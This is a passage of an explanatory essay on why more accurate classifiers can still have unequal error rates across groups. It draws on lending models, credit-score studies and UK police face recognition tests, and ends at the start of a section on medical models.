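Even equally informative inputs can produce a gap if the groups differ on average. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, shows this with a model of a lender. Each applicant has a repayment ability, A, and repays if it is above zero. The lender can't observe A, so it gives each applicant a score, S, equal to the average ability of people with the same financial data. No better score is possible with those data. An applicant's ability is then

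A = S + ε

where ε is whatever the data do not capture. Reich assumes that S and ε each follow a bell curve. There are two groups, H and L, and L has the lower average ability. The financial data fully account for this difference, so people with the same data have the same average ability in both groups.

The size of the problem depends on γ, the share of the variation in ability within a group that the score explains. If the data are useless, γ is 0, and if they determine ability exactly, it is 1. Among people in a group whose true ability is a, the average score is

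(1 − γ) × (the group's average ability) + γ × a

The average score therefore combines people's own ability with their group's average. If two equally able people come from groups whose averages differ by 1, their scores will differ on average by 0.5 at γ = 0.5, 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

This happens even though the lender never looks at anyone's group. Financial data that point to high ability are rarer in L, so a very able person from L is more likely to owe some of that ability to things that aren't in the data and that the score therefore leaves out.

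Once the lender applies a cutoff, the difference in scores becomes a difference in error rates. Suppose that average ability is 0 in H and −1 in L, with a variance of 2 in each group, and that the lender approves everyone with a score above zero. These are the people who are more likely than not to repay. Reich's model then implies the following error rates:

| γ in both groups | Difference in scores at equal ability | FNR in H | FNR in L | Difference | Ratio |
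|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25.0% | 54.9% | 29.9 points | 2.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10.2% | 18.9% | 8.7 points | 1.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 2.2 points | 1.70 |

As with the two-score test, better information brings the difference close to zero, but the ratio levels off at about 1.6.

The gap also depends on how selective the lender is. At γ = 0.5, a lender with a strict cutoff of 1 approves 29% of the good borrowers in H and 9% of those in L. A lender with a lenient cutoff of −1 approves 97% and 88%. At the strict cutoff, even a score that matched ability exactly would leave a gap, with 48% approved in H and 33% in L. The lender would be turning away people who would repay by a narrow margin, and they make up a larger share of the good borrowers in L than in H.

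Reich found the same pattern in a US census survey. A simple model used people's assets, debts and income to predict whether they would report paying their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. About 93% of people educated beyond high school did so, compared with 89% of the rest. Although these base rates differed by only four points, at every cutoff the model approved a smaller share of the less-educated people who went on to pay than of the more-educated people who did. The model had only three inputs and predicted payment of household bills rather than loans, so we can infer little about real lenders from the size of the gap.

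### What equal true-positive rates require

Reich also proves a theorem that does not depend on bell curves. It covers any classifier that makes some errors of both kinds in each of two groups with different base rates. For the true-positive rate in L, the group with the lower base rate, to be at least as high as in H, at least one of these must hold:

- L is over-represented among positive decisions, meaning that its share of the approvals is larger than its share of the people who would repay.
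- Decisions about L are more reliable. An approval is at least as likely to be correct in L as in H, and a rejection is more likely to be correct.

This is because a group's true-positive rate equals its PPV multiplied by its approval rate and divided by its base rate. If L is not over-represented, its ratio of approval rate to base rate is no higher than H's, so its true-positive rate can match H's only if its PPV is at least as high. A similar calculation shows that rejections must be more reliable in L than in H.

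The two-score test, with base rates of 50% in A and 20% in B, meets neither condition. Its positive and negative results are 90% reliable in both groups, and B has 29% of the positive people but only 20% of the flagged ones. Suppose a new measurement changed the scores in B to 0.975 and 0.025 and left those in A at 0.9 and 0.1. The FNR would then be about 10% in both groups, but the test would make only a quarter as many errors in B as in A. An equal gain in accuracy in both groups would therefore not have been enough to equalize the FNRs.

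This would satisfy equal opportunity but move the test further from equalized odds, because the FPR in B would fall from 1.6% to 0.6% while the FPR in A stayed at 10%. Reich proves that a classifier that makes errors can satisfy equalized odds only if it over-represents the group with the lower base rate, however reliable its decisions about that group are. That group has more negatives for each positive, so at the same error rates it gets more false positives for each true positive. Reich doubts that lenders need equal FPRs, since it may not matter whether people who would default have the same chance of a loan in both groups.

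### Why hiding group membership does not help

Removing group membership from the data, a common way for lenders to try to avoid discrimination, has no effect in Reich's model. People with the same score have the same average ability in both groups, so a lender that knew everyone's group would give the same scores and choose the same cutoff.

In a 1977 model by the economists Aigner and Cain, employers see a noisy test result for each applicant and deliberately adjust it towards the average of the applicant's group. Hiding the applicant's group would prevent this adjustment. In Reich's model, however, the group average enters through income, assets and debts, which the lender has good reason to use. Removing those inputs too would lower γ, which can widen the gap.

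Real data do not always meet Reich's assumption that the same financial record means the same average ability in both groups. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lending platform. Such lenders exclude race and gender from their models to comply with the law. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups, which suggests that the platform was more lenient with these borrowers. In such a case, leaving out group membership affects people's scores and may even favour a group that usually fares worse.

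### Gathering more information about one group

Adding information might reduce the gap in error rates, even if hiding information does not. Reich calls gathering extra data on the lower-average group "affirmative information" and compares it with affirmative action, in which the lender lowers the cutoff for that group. In the bell-curve model, suppose extra data raise γ in L from 0.5 to 0.8, while γ in H stays at 0.5. At the strict cutoff of 1, the share of good borrowers in L who get a loan rises from 9% to 23%, compared with 29% in H. At the lenient cutoff of −1, it rises from 88% to 98%, slightly above the 97% in H.

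Reich tried both policies on the census survey. For affirmative information, a new model for less-educated people used many more of the survey's questions, including ones about food security, family structure and participation in social programs. This lowered the average squared loss for that group from 0.098 to 0.092. For affirmative action, Reich lowered the group's cutoff until its true-positive rate matched the more-educated group's.

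With cutoffs otherwise unchanged, affirmative action raised the true-positive rate of less-educated people more than affirmative information did, but a smaller share of the loans would have been repaid. When Reich let the lender choose new cutoffs to maximise profit, affirmative action made the lender stricter overall, so the true-positive rate rose modestly for less-educated people and fell for more-educated people. Affirmative information left the more-educated group's rate about the same. It raised the less-educated group's rate more than affirmative action did, except where defaults cost the lender very little.

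That exception arises because better information spreads scores out. A wider spread lifts more good borrowers above a high cutoff, but it pushes more people below a low one, which works against the gain from greater accuracy. Reich also notes that gathering data costs money. It would also burden applicants, because only less-educated people would have to answer questions about food and welfare to get a loan. A lender could avoid singling them out by asking everyone, but part of the benefit would then go to the group that already does better.

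### Splitting a gap into noise, bias and variance

Before gathering data, a developer needs to know what kind of data is missing. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide each group's error rate into three parts. To define these parts, they imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of people. They treat the most common prediction for each person as the typical one.

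| Part of the error | What it is | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Error that remains with the best possible prediction from the inputs | New inputs that say more about the outcome |
| Bias | Error from a typical prediction that differs from the best possible one | A kind of model flexible enough to fit both groups |
| Variance | Error from predictions that change with the sample used for training | More training cases |

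Noise is the irreducible error, and bias and variance together make up the excess risk. "Bias" here is a statistical term and does not imply prejudice. For example, a model that can only fit straight lines has high bias in a group whose risk rises and then falls with age.

The gap between two groups is then

gap = | difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance |

This applies to the FNR, the FPR and the overall error rate. Suppose the hospital's 35-point FNR gap consisted of 10 points of noise, 5 of bias and 20 of variance. Unlimited training data would remove the 20 points of variance and leave a gap of 15. A more flexible model might remove the 5 points of bias, and only a new measurement could remove the 10 points of noise.

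The differences can also have opposite signs. If B had 10 points less noise than A but 12 points more variance, B's error would be only 2 points higher. Collecting enough data to eliminate the variance would improve predictions for B but widen the gap to 10 points, with A now having the higher error.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the groups differ in noise, a model can close the gap on average only by using new information or by predicting less accurately than its inputs allow. Some methods take the second approach, randomly changing a share of the predictions to equalize error rates. Chen and colleagues object to this in medicine, and think developers should consider such methods only when the model is already close to the best possible one and nothing more can be measured.

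It is easier to define the three parts than to measure them. A developer can estimate variance by retraining a model on random subsets of the data. Noise and bias are hard to tell apart when there are many inputs, because nobody knows what the best possible prediction would be. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure how the error rate falls as the training set grows, and fit a curve of the form

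error rate = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training cases and α, β and δ are constants estimated from the measurements. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Fitting a separate curve for each group gives a forecast of the gap.

### What more data did for income and mortality predictions

Chen and colleagues tested this in 2018 on a version of the Adult dataset with 32,561 people. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Gender was not among its inputs. The results, with 95% margins of error for the error rates, were:

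| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| FNR | 38.8% ± 2.6 | 44.8% ± 6.4 |
| FPR | 11.1% ± 1.1 | 3.3% ± 0.8 |
| Average squared loss | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Estimated noise | 10–19% | 4–7% |

Women were easier to predict overall, with less than half the average squared loss of men, mainly because most women in the data earned less than $50,000 and were easy to classify. The model still missed 45% of the women who earned more, compared with 39% of the men who did. The margins of error overlap, so that gap could be due to chance, but the FPR gap is too large to be explained by chance. Both gaps are in the direction that Camp's result predicts for a group with a lower base rate.

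Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the FNR gap by 40%. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would leave an FNR gap of about 4 points and an FPR gap of about 8. The FPR gap was already 7.8 points, so adding people to the training set would not reduce it and would remove only about a third of the remaining FNR gap. These forecasts are rough because δ is hard to estimate from training sets of ordinary size.

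To find out which new inputs might help, Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups where the gap was unusually large. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of the high-earning women and 46% of the high-earning men. They suggest, but did not test, that the available data explain less about pay for female managers than for male managers, and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories might help.

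In another experiment, a model used clinical notes from the first 48 hours of 25,879 patients' intensive-care stays to predict which of them would die in hospital. Error rates differed between ethnic groups. Hispanic patients had the lowest, although they made up only 3.4% of the total, while white patients made up 71%. About 10% of Hispanic patients and 11% of Black patients died, yet the model's error rates for these two groups were very different. So neither group size nor base rates can fully explain the gaps.

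The gaps were larger for some illnesses. Among cancer patients, the share of wrong predictions ranged from 12% in one ethnic group to 30% in another, and among cardiac patients it ranged from 5% to 20%. These are overall error rates, so they do not show whether the model missed deaths or wrongly predicted them. Some of the spread is probably due to chance, because the smallest ethnic group had fewer than 600 patients in total and Chen and colleagues searched 50 topics in the notes for large differences. Still, a hospital could use the results to decide where to look for missing information, such as details of cancer treatment that the early notes leave out.

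Adding examples from the less represented group can sometimes be enough to close a gap in error. Chen and colleagues also predicted book review ratings from the text of the reviews, and the average squared loss was 0.22 for books by men and 0.36 for books by women. They estimated that adding more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate this gap.

### When more data from a group help that group

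Developers often respond to a gap by balancing the training data so that every group makes up an equal share. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested when this works. They further trained models that already performed a task, such as finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, on 11 versions of a dataset. The share of one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, while the total number of cases stayed the same. They repeated this for many ways of dividing chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments into groups.

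The results varied widely. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether all or none of the additional training images came from them. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when none of the additional training images came from that source.

The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data. Patients with support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, accounted for less than a fifth of the original chest X-rays, but raising their share did not improve the model's predictions for them. A larger share also did not reliably help the groups for which the model had initially performed worst.

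Alloula and colleagues propose that whether a model needs examples from both groups depends on how differently it represents them. A neural network converts each image or text into a list of numbers before it makes a prediction. If these lists are similar for the two groups among cases with the same correct answer, what the model learns from one group also applies to the other; otherwise, it needs examples from both.

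Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. A digit's color made little difference to its list of numbers, and a network trained further only on red digits did just as well on green ones. Low and high digits had clearly different lists, and when the researchers reduced the share of either group in the training data, accuracy on that group dropped sharply.

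They also prove a limit for the case where only the network's final step is retrained. Let d be the largest difference between two groups in the probability that their lists fall in any given region, among cases with the same correct answer. Changing the mix of groups can change one group's accuracy by at most 2d plus the change in overall accuracy. The limit is loose, since d was 0.17 for low and high digits, which would allow a change of 34 percentage points even with no change in overall accuracy. Across all the datasets, d was correlated with the measured effect of changing the mix, which is better evidence than the limit.

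Developers can check this before they spend money on data. In two large models for reading X-rays, patients' gender and ethnicity made less difference to the lists of numbers than the imaging procedure or the angle of the X-ray. As expected, balancing the training data by gender or ethnicity had little effect, while balancing it by procedure or angle raised the groups' average accuracy by two to three points.

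In these experiments, Alloula and colleagues replaced cases from one group with cases from another, so the results do not show what happens when a developer adds new cases without removing any. They also measured accuracy as the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, which can hide opposite changes in a group's FNR and FPR. They warn against using their findings as an excuse to stop investing in data on marginalised groups.

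### Who gains from a more accurate credit model

*Predictably Unequal?* (2022) tests whether better predictions of default help all groups of US mortgage borrowers equally, by comparing traditional statistical models with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simple simulation of the credit market, the new models also increased differences in interest rates between and within groups.

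A more powerful model could do this by inferring a borrower's race from other facts, or by fitting the relationship between those facts and default more closely. *Predictably Unequal?* attributes the changes mainly to the closer fit. A flexible model gives different scores to people whom a simpler model scored alike, and some of them are riskier than their old scores implied. But the study measures who would get a better deal, not error rates. A group can lose on average from a new model even if it makes fewer mistakes about the group's good borrowers.

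Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) reported a more hopeful result in *Credit Scores*, which compared a widely used commercial credit score with a machine-learning model that predicted serious late payment from the same kind of credit records. The AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, averaged about 85% for the commercial score and 91% for the new model. The improvement was largest for young, low-income and minority borrowers. The new model also ranked these borrowers as less risky than the commercial score did in most cases, particularly those who did not go on to default.

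Albanesi and Vamossy think this is because the new model relied less on the length of credit history and on recent credit applications. Young and minority borrowers often have short histories and apply for credit more often. The commercial score gave both factors too much weight as signs of risk, an error that a better model can correct.

The two results do not necessarily conflict, because one concerns mortgage borrowers and a traditional statistical model, while the other concerns consumers in general and a commercial score that has its own faults. Albanesi and Vamossy's credit records also contained no information on race, only zip codes, so their results for minority borrowers are less certain than those for young borrowers.

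Blattner and Nelson (2021) disagree more sharply, arguing in *How Costly is Noise?* that better models can do little about the gap in accuracy. They studied another commercial score using records for 50 million US consumers. Among mortgage applicants, its AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income people than for others. Lenders never learn whether an applicant they rejected would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at whether people defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

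To find the cause of the difference in accuracy, Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, and also tried giving minority applicants more weight in training. Neither change reduced the difference much, whether they used simple models or machine learning with hundreds of inputs. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this suggests that bias was not the main cause. About half the difference came from what was in the credit files. Minority and low-income applicants more often had "thin" files, with few loans or few years of history, and more often had a past default. Blattner and Nelson conclude that much of the rest arose because default was inherently harder to predict in these groups, as it would be if their incomes depended more on the state of the economy.

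Albanesi and Vamossy's model shows that some of the commercial scores' errors about disadvantaged borrowers were avoidable. Blattner and Nelson's results show that a gap in accuracy can persist after a developer corrects such errors, because a model cannot recover information that the files do not contain. A lender may therefore need to improve both its model and its data.

Blattner and Nelson also found that, in their model of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for every group shrank the disparities in approval rates by up to half, even with each group's default rate unchanged. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders had been wrong to reject. Lenders' decisions also affect the data, because people who cannot get a loan build up no record of repaying one. Their credit files stay thin and their future scores stay noisy.

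## Face recognition: near-perfect matching with unequal false matches

Face recognition is a stricter test than credit scoring of whether accuracy closes gaps in error rates. Credit models make many mistakes about every group, so unequal error rates are unsurprising, but the best face recognition algorithms now find the right person in a large collection of photos almost every time.

### How a face search works

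A face recognition algorithm turns each photo into a list of numbers. It compares the lists from two photos and gives the pair a similarity score, which should be high if both show the same person and low otherwise. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison. A search compares one photo, called the probe, with every photo in a database and returns the people with the highest scores. The operator can set a threshold so the search returns only people who score above it.

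Testers run mated searches, in which the person in the probe also has a photo in the database, and non-mated searches, in which they do not. Mated searches are the positive cases, and the FNR is the share that fail to return the right person. Non-mated searches are the negative cases, and the FPR is the share that return anyone.

A non-mated search succeeds only if every photo in the database scores below the threshold. Suppose the chance that two strangers match is f, and that comparisons are independent of each other. The chance of at least one false match among N photos is then

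FPR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If the chance of a false match between photos of two different people is one in a million, a search of 10,000 photos has a false positive rate of about 1%. If the chance is ten in a million for another group, that group's false positive rate is 9.5%. Strangers who match usually resemble each other in sex, age and ethnicity, so the rate depends mostly on how many photos in the database show people like the person being searched for. A group with more photos in the database therefore gets more false matches, even if the algorithm tells its members apart as well as it does members of other groups.

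The formula is only an approximation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms from developers around the world, notes in *FRTE Demographics* that some search algorithms do more than a series of separate comparisons. Testers have to measure those algorithms' error rates directly.

### Scores that run higher in one group

*Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, NIST's guide to its published results, warns that a similarity score is not a probability. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photos show the same person, and the chance it does imply can differ between groups. Most systems still apply one threshold to everyone because they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the probe photo.

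Suppose the highest score in each non-mated search follows a bell curve, with the same spread in groups A and B, but that the curve for B sits one standard deviation higher. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread.) The table shows what happens as the operator raises the shared threshold:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above A's average | FPR in A | FPR in B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
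| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 points | 7 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.1 points | 17 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 0.13 points | 43 |

A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate in both groups and brings the difference between the two rates close to zero, but their ratio keeps growing. If true matches also score higher in group B, the algorithm will miss fewer people in B, so group A will have the higher false negative rate even though B has the higher false positive rate.

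This gap arises because the same similarity score is stronger evidence of a match in one group than in the other, not because of base rates. A developer can in principle correct this. According to NIST, scores can be higher for a group that had too few photos in the training data. False matches occur mainly because faces are anatomically similar, even in excellent photos, so a better camera will not prevent them.

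Missed matches depend much more on the photo than false matches do. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. Better photography can reduce gaps in the false negative rate (FNR) that arise this way.

### The test of the UK police algorithm

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, reports a test of the algorithm that UK police use to search the Police National Database. Police use the algorithm, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, for retrospective searches, in which they try to identify someone from an existing image, such as a frame of security video.

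The test used photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The volunteers posed in 2022 for custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures, and selfies. The laboratory placed one portrait of each volunteer in a database of about 180,000 photos. The rest of the database consisted of real custody photos, about 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White women and men. The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the database and 3,914 with that portrait removed.

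With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, or 99.91%. It ranked the right person second in two of the other three and could not process the photo in the last. With so few errors, error rates in mated searches could hardly differ between groups. But without a threshold, every non-mated search also returns a list of candidates, all of them wrong, and the 99.91% does not account for these errors.

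The groups separated once the laboratory applied a threshold:

| Threshold | FPR, White | FPR, Asian | FPR, Black | FNR, White | FNR, Asian | FNR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 13.1% |

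As in the bell-curve example, the difference between the FPRs for Black and White volunteers shrinks as the threshold rises, from 39 percentage points at 0.70 to 5 at 0.80. Their ratio, however, grows from 4 to more than 100. If both kinds of search count equally, about 98% of the results at 0.80 were correct, but this overall figure does not show the gap between the groups.

At 0.80, the standard errors of the FPRs were 0.04 points for White, 1.1 for Asian and 1.5 for Black volunteers. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so the gap between White volunteers and the other two groups is too large to be due to chance. The exact ratio between the rates is very uncertain, though, because the standard error for White volunteers is as large as their FPR, as would happen if all their false matches came from one person.

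The stricter threshold of 0.90 replaced the gap in the FPR with a gap in the FNR. There were no false matches, but the algorithm found only 86.9% of Black volunteers, compared with 91.3% of White and 97.9% of Asian volunteers (standard errors of 1.8, 1.0 and 0.6 percentage points).

Of the five thresholds, 0.85 gave the highest accuracy, at almost 99%. At that threshold, the groups' FPRs differed by less than one percentage point, which the laboratory did not consider statistically significant, and their FNRs differed by at most about 2.5 points. On these photos, choosing a good threshold removed most of both gaps.

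Dividing the volunteers by both ethnicity and sex gives a different picture of who was affected. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors:

| Group | Volunteers | FPR at 0.80 | FNR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% ± 0.9 | 3.1% ± 1.0 |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% ± 2.2 | 1.0% ± 0.5 |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% ± 2.6 | 9.9% ± 2.1 |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% ± 0.3 | 17.0% ± 2.9 |
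| White women | 82 | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 7.9% ± 1.3 |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 9.5% ± 1.5 |

The 5.5% FPR for Black volunteers is an average of 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate for Black men was well below that for Asian men. At a threshold of 0.90, Black women also had a lower FNR than Black men, as one would expect if all their scores were higher, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPR also differed by age, with 5.2% for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

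Shifted scores do not explain all the results in the table. Black women had a higher FPR than White women, but their FNR at 0.90 was no lower. Their true-match scores must therefore have varied more, or been lower relative to the scores for pairs of strangers.

A match was also less reliable for some groups than for others. If half of all searches were for people in the database, then at a threshold of 0.80, about 9% of the searches for Black women that returned a match would be for someone who was not in the database, compared with 0.04% for White volunteers. COMPAS also had unequal error rates, but its high-risk label was about equally reliable for Black and White defendants.

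The test's rates do not carry over directly to police work. The volunteers' photos were sharp and mostly well posed, while security video often is not. The real database also has a different make-up and holds more than 19 million photos, about 100 times as many as the test. If its make-up matched police arrest figures, it would contain more than 400 times as many photos of White men as the test database did, but only about six times as many of Black women. White men would then have many more chances of a false match than they had in the test. The test measures how well the algorithm tells apart members of each group, not which group gets the most false matches in practice.

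### Whose photos the police search for

In a retrospective search, a false match can lead the police to suspect someone in the database who resembles the unknown person in the probe. Any harm falls on the person in the database, not the person in the probe, so the laboratory also counted who appeared on the candidate lists in non-mated searches.

With equal numbers of probe photos from the six groups and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and White men 4%. When the laboratory weighted the probes to match police arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose to 29%. It concluded that the choice of whose photos to search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

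This is true of the total number of people wrongly listed, but the algorithm still makes a difference. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests in those figures and White men for 69%. Black women therefore appeared as false candidates about nine times as often as their share of the searches would suggest, and White men less than half as often. Part of the excess arose because the laboratory balanced the database, which therefore held far more photos of Black women than the arrest figures would imply. Without a threshold, Black women made up 4% of the false candidates.

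Police choices matter more directly when an officer photographs someone in the street and searches for a match immediately, because a false match then affects the person photographed. In South Wales in 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those officers checked this way but about 7% of the population, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that draws on Guardian reporting. At those rates, even an algorithm with the same FPR for everyone would produce about four times as many false matches per head of population among minorities as among everyone else.

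### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, knew of the problem long before the public did. It had the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold but reversed the decision a month later.

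*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reported the reason from internal documents. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that gave a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The documents acknowledged that the higher threshold significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but said that a "once effective tactic" now returned "results of limited benefit".

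These percentages do not show how much useful information the police lost. Of every 100 searches, 42 no longer gave a possible match, but some of those matches would have been false. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. But true matches score lower when the probe is blurred or badly lit, so in real cases the police may have lost many more. Nobody can judge the decision without knowing how many of the lost matches were correct. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not even tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

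By November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only when the laboratory's report was about to be published, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

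Police continued to use the system heavily, making 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectors' figures in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from the face recognition vendor CaraComp. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to Bot Mutiny, they also found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries before they acted on it. The Home Office and the police rely on human checks to catch false matches, so this misunderstanding weakens the main protection for the groups that get more of them.

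### How the replacement algorithm tested

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and database design, so the two algorithms can be compared directly (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025).

The new algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 mated searches. Its scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's. The lowest score for a true match was 3981, and the highest for a stranger was 3051. Any threshold between the two gave an FNR and an FPR of zero in every group, so higher accuracy did close the gap here.

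Differences between the groups reappeared when the laboratory moved the threshold out of that range. The most informative comparison is between settings at which the two algorithms have a similar overall FPR:

| Algorithm and threshold | Overall FPR | FPR, White women | FPR, Black women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 9.8 points | about 100 |
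| Idemia, 2212 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 2.7 points | 3.5 |
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% | 35.3 points | 12 |
| Idemia, 1860 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.6% | 7.7 points | 2.0 |

The newer algorithm makes fewer mistakes. When its threshold is lowered until it produces about as many false matches as the old algorithm, it also spreads them much more evenly across groups, so both the difference and the ratio between the groups' false match rates are smaller. This suggests that its similarity scores for pairs of different people are on nearly the same scale in every group.

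Some gaps remain. At a threshold that gave an overall FPR of 5%, the FPR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, with standard errors of 2.3 and 1.2 points. The variation across all six groups narrowly missed statistical significance in the laboratory's test. At a very strict threshold, where the algorithm missed 5% of true matches overall, the FNR was 9.8% for Black women and 4.7% for Black men, a significant difference. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", which is true only at some thresholds.

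The perfect result also depends on the conditions of the test. The laboratory used the same photos to find the error-free range and to report no errors within it, and a new set of volunteers might narrow that range. Poor images would lower the scores of true matches. A database of 19 million photos would include more lookalikes, which would raise the highest scores of strangers. Each of these changes could make the two sets of scores overlap, and the police would again have to choose between missed matches and false ones.

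A newer version of the old algorithm might also have helped. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police database still used version 5.5 when Cognitec's current version was 5.9. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias, but it gave no error rates by group.

Parallel Parliament's *Police* records a minister telling Parliament in early 2026 that police would test the new service "in the coming months", with £26 million set aside for a national system. Wilding and Boffey had reported that the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in use that year. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, announced in November 2026, sets out government plans for a law on police face recognition and an independent body to enforce its standards.

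### NIST's ratio of worst to best

The UK tests covered two algorithms. NIST publishes results for many more, including a ratio that shows how much each algorithm's false-match rate varies between groups. NIST divides people into 50 groups by sex, five age bands and five regions of birth. It compares good portraits of different people from the same group and records how often the algorithm wrongly matches them. The ratio is the highest group false-match rate divided by the lowest.

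For this comparison, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false-match rate is 3 in 100,000. It then lists the algorithms with a summary of how often each one fails to match two photos of the same person, so that readers can look at the most accurate first. Because every algorithm has the same overall false-match rate, a high rank does not indicate how evenly false matches are spread across groups.

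Even the best-performing system in March 2025 produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for East European men aged 35 to 50, according to research that CaraComp cites from an article published by the Federation of American Scientists. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be 358 in a million. Both rates are small, but by the formula for searches, looking for a stranger among 1,000 people from the same group would give a false match 0.1% of the time for the men and 30% of the time for the women.

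The ratio of the highest to the lowest false match rate among 50 groups exaggerates the typical gap. NIST also compares the highest rate with the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, an average based on ratios rather than differences. If three groups have rates of 1, 10 and 100 per million, the highest rate is 100 times the lowest but only 10 times the geometric mean.

Search algorithms vary just as widely. NIST's guide to the search results describes one algorithm with an FPR about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. For another algorithm, the rates are no more than three times those for East European women.

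The number of women from each group in the database also affects these figures. The database contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and 11,000 West African women. East Asian women therefore have more than three times as many chances of a false match as East European women, and West African women have fewer than half as many. If the search formula is used to adjust for these differences, the chance that two strangers match would be about 60 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 50 times as high for West African women. These two ratios are similar, although the published ratios differ tenfold.

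In its 2019 report on demographic effects, NIST found that the search algorithms with the most equal false-positive rates were also among the most accurate. The Idemia test fits that finding, but the ratio of 358 shows that an algorithm can lead on accuracy and still have a very large gap. This may be partly because the ratio comes from single comparisons and the 2019 finding from searches, where some algorithms do more than compare photos one by one. A police force can get more equal false-match rates without giving up accuracy, but it cannot choose the right algorithm from an accuracy ranking alone. It also has to check the false-match rates for each group, at the threshold and on the kind of photos it will use.

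## Medicine: missed diagnoses and misleading labels

In the face recognition tests, the testers knew who was in each photo. Medical models can rarely be checked against such reliable answers, because the records contain a doctor's judgement or some other measure that stands in for illness. A gap in measured error rates can therefore come from the model or from the records, and faulty records can also hide a real gap.

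### An expert-level model and three radiologists

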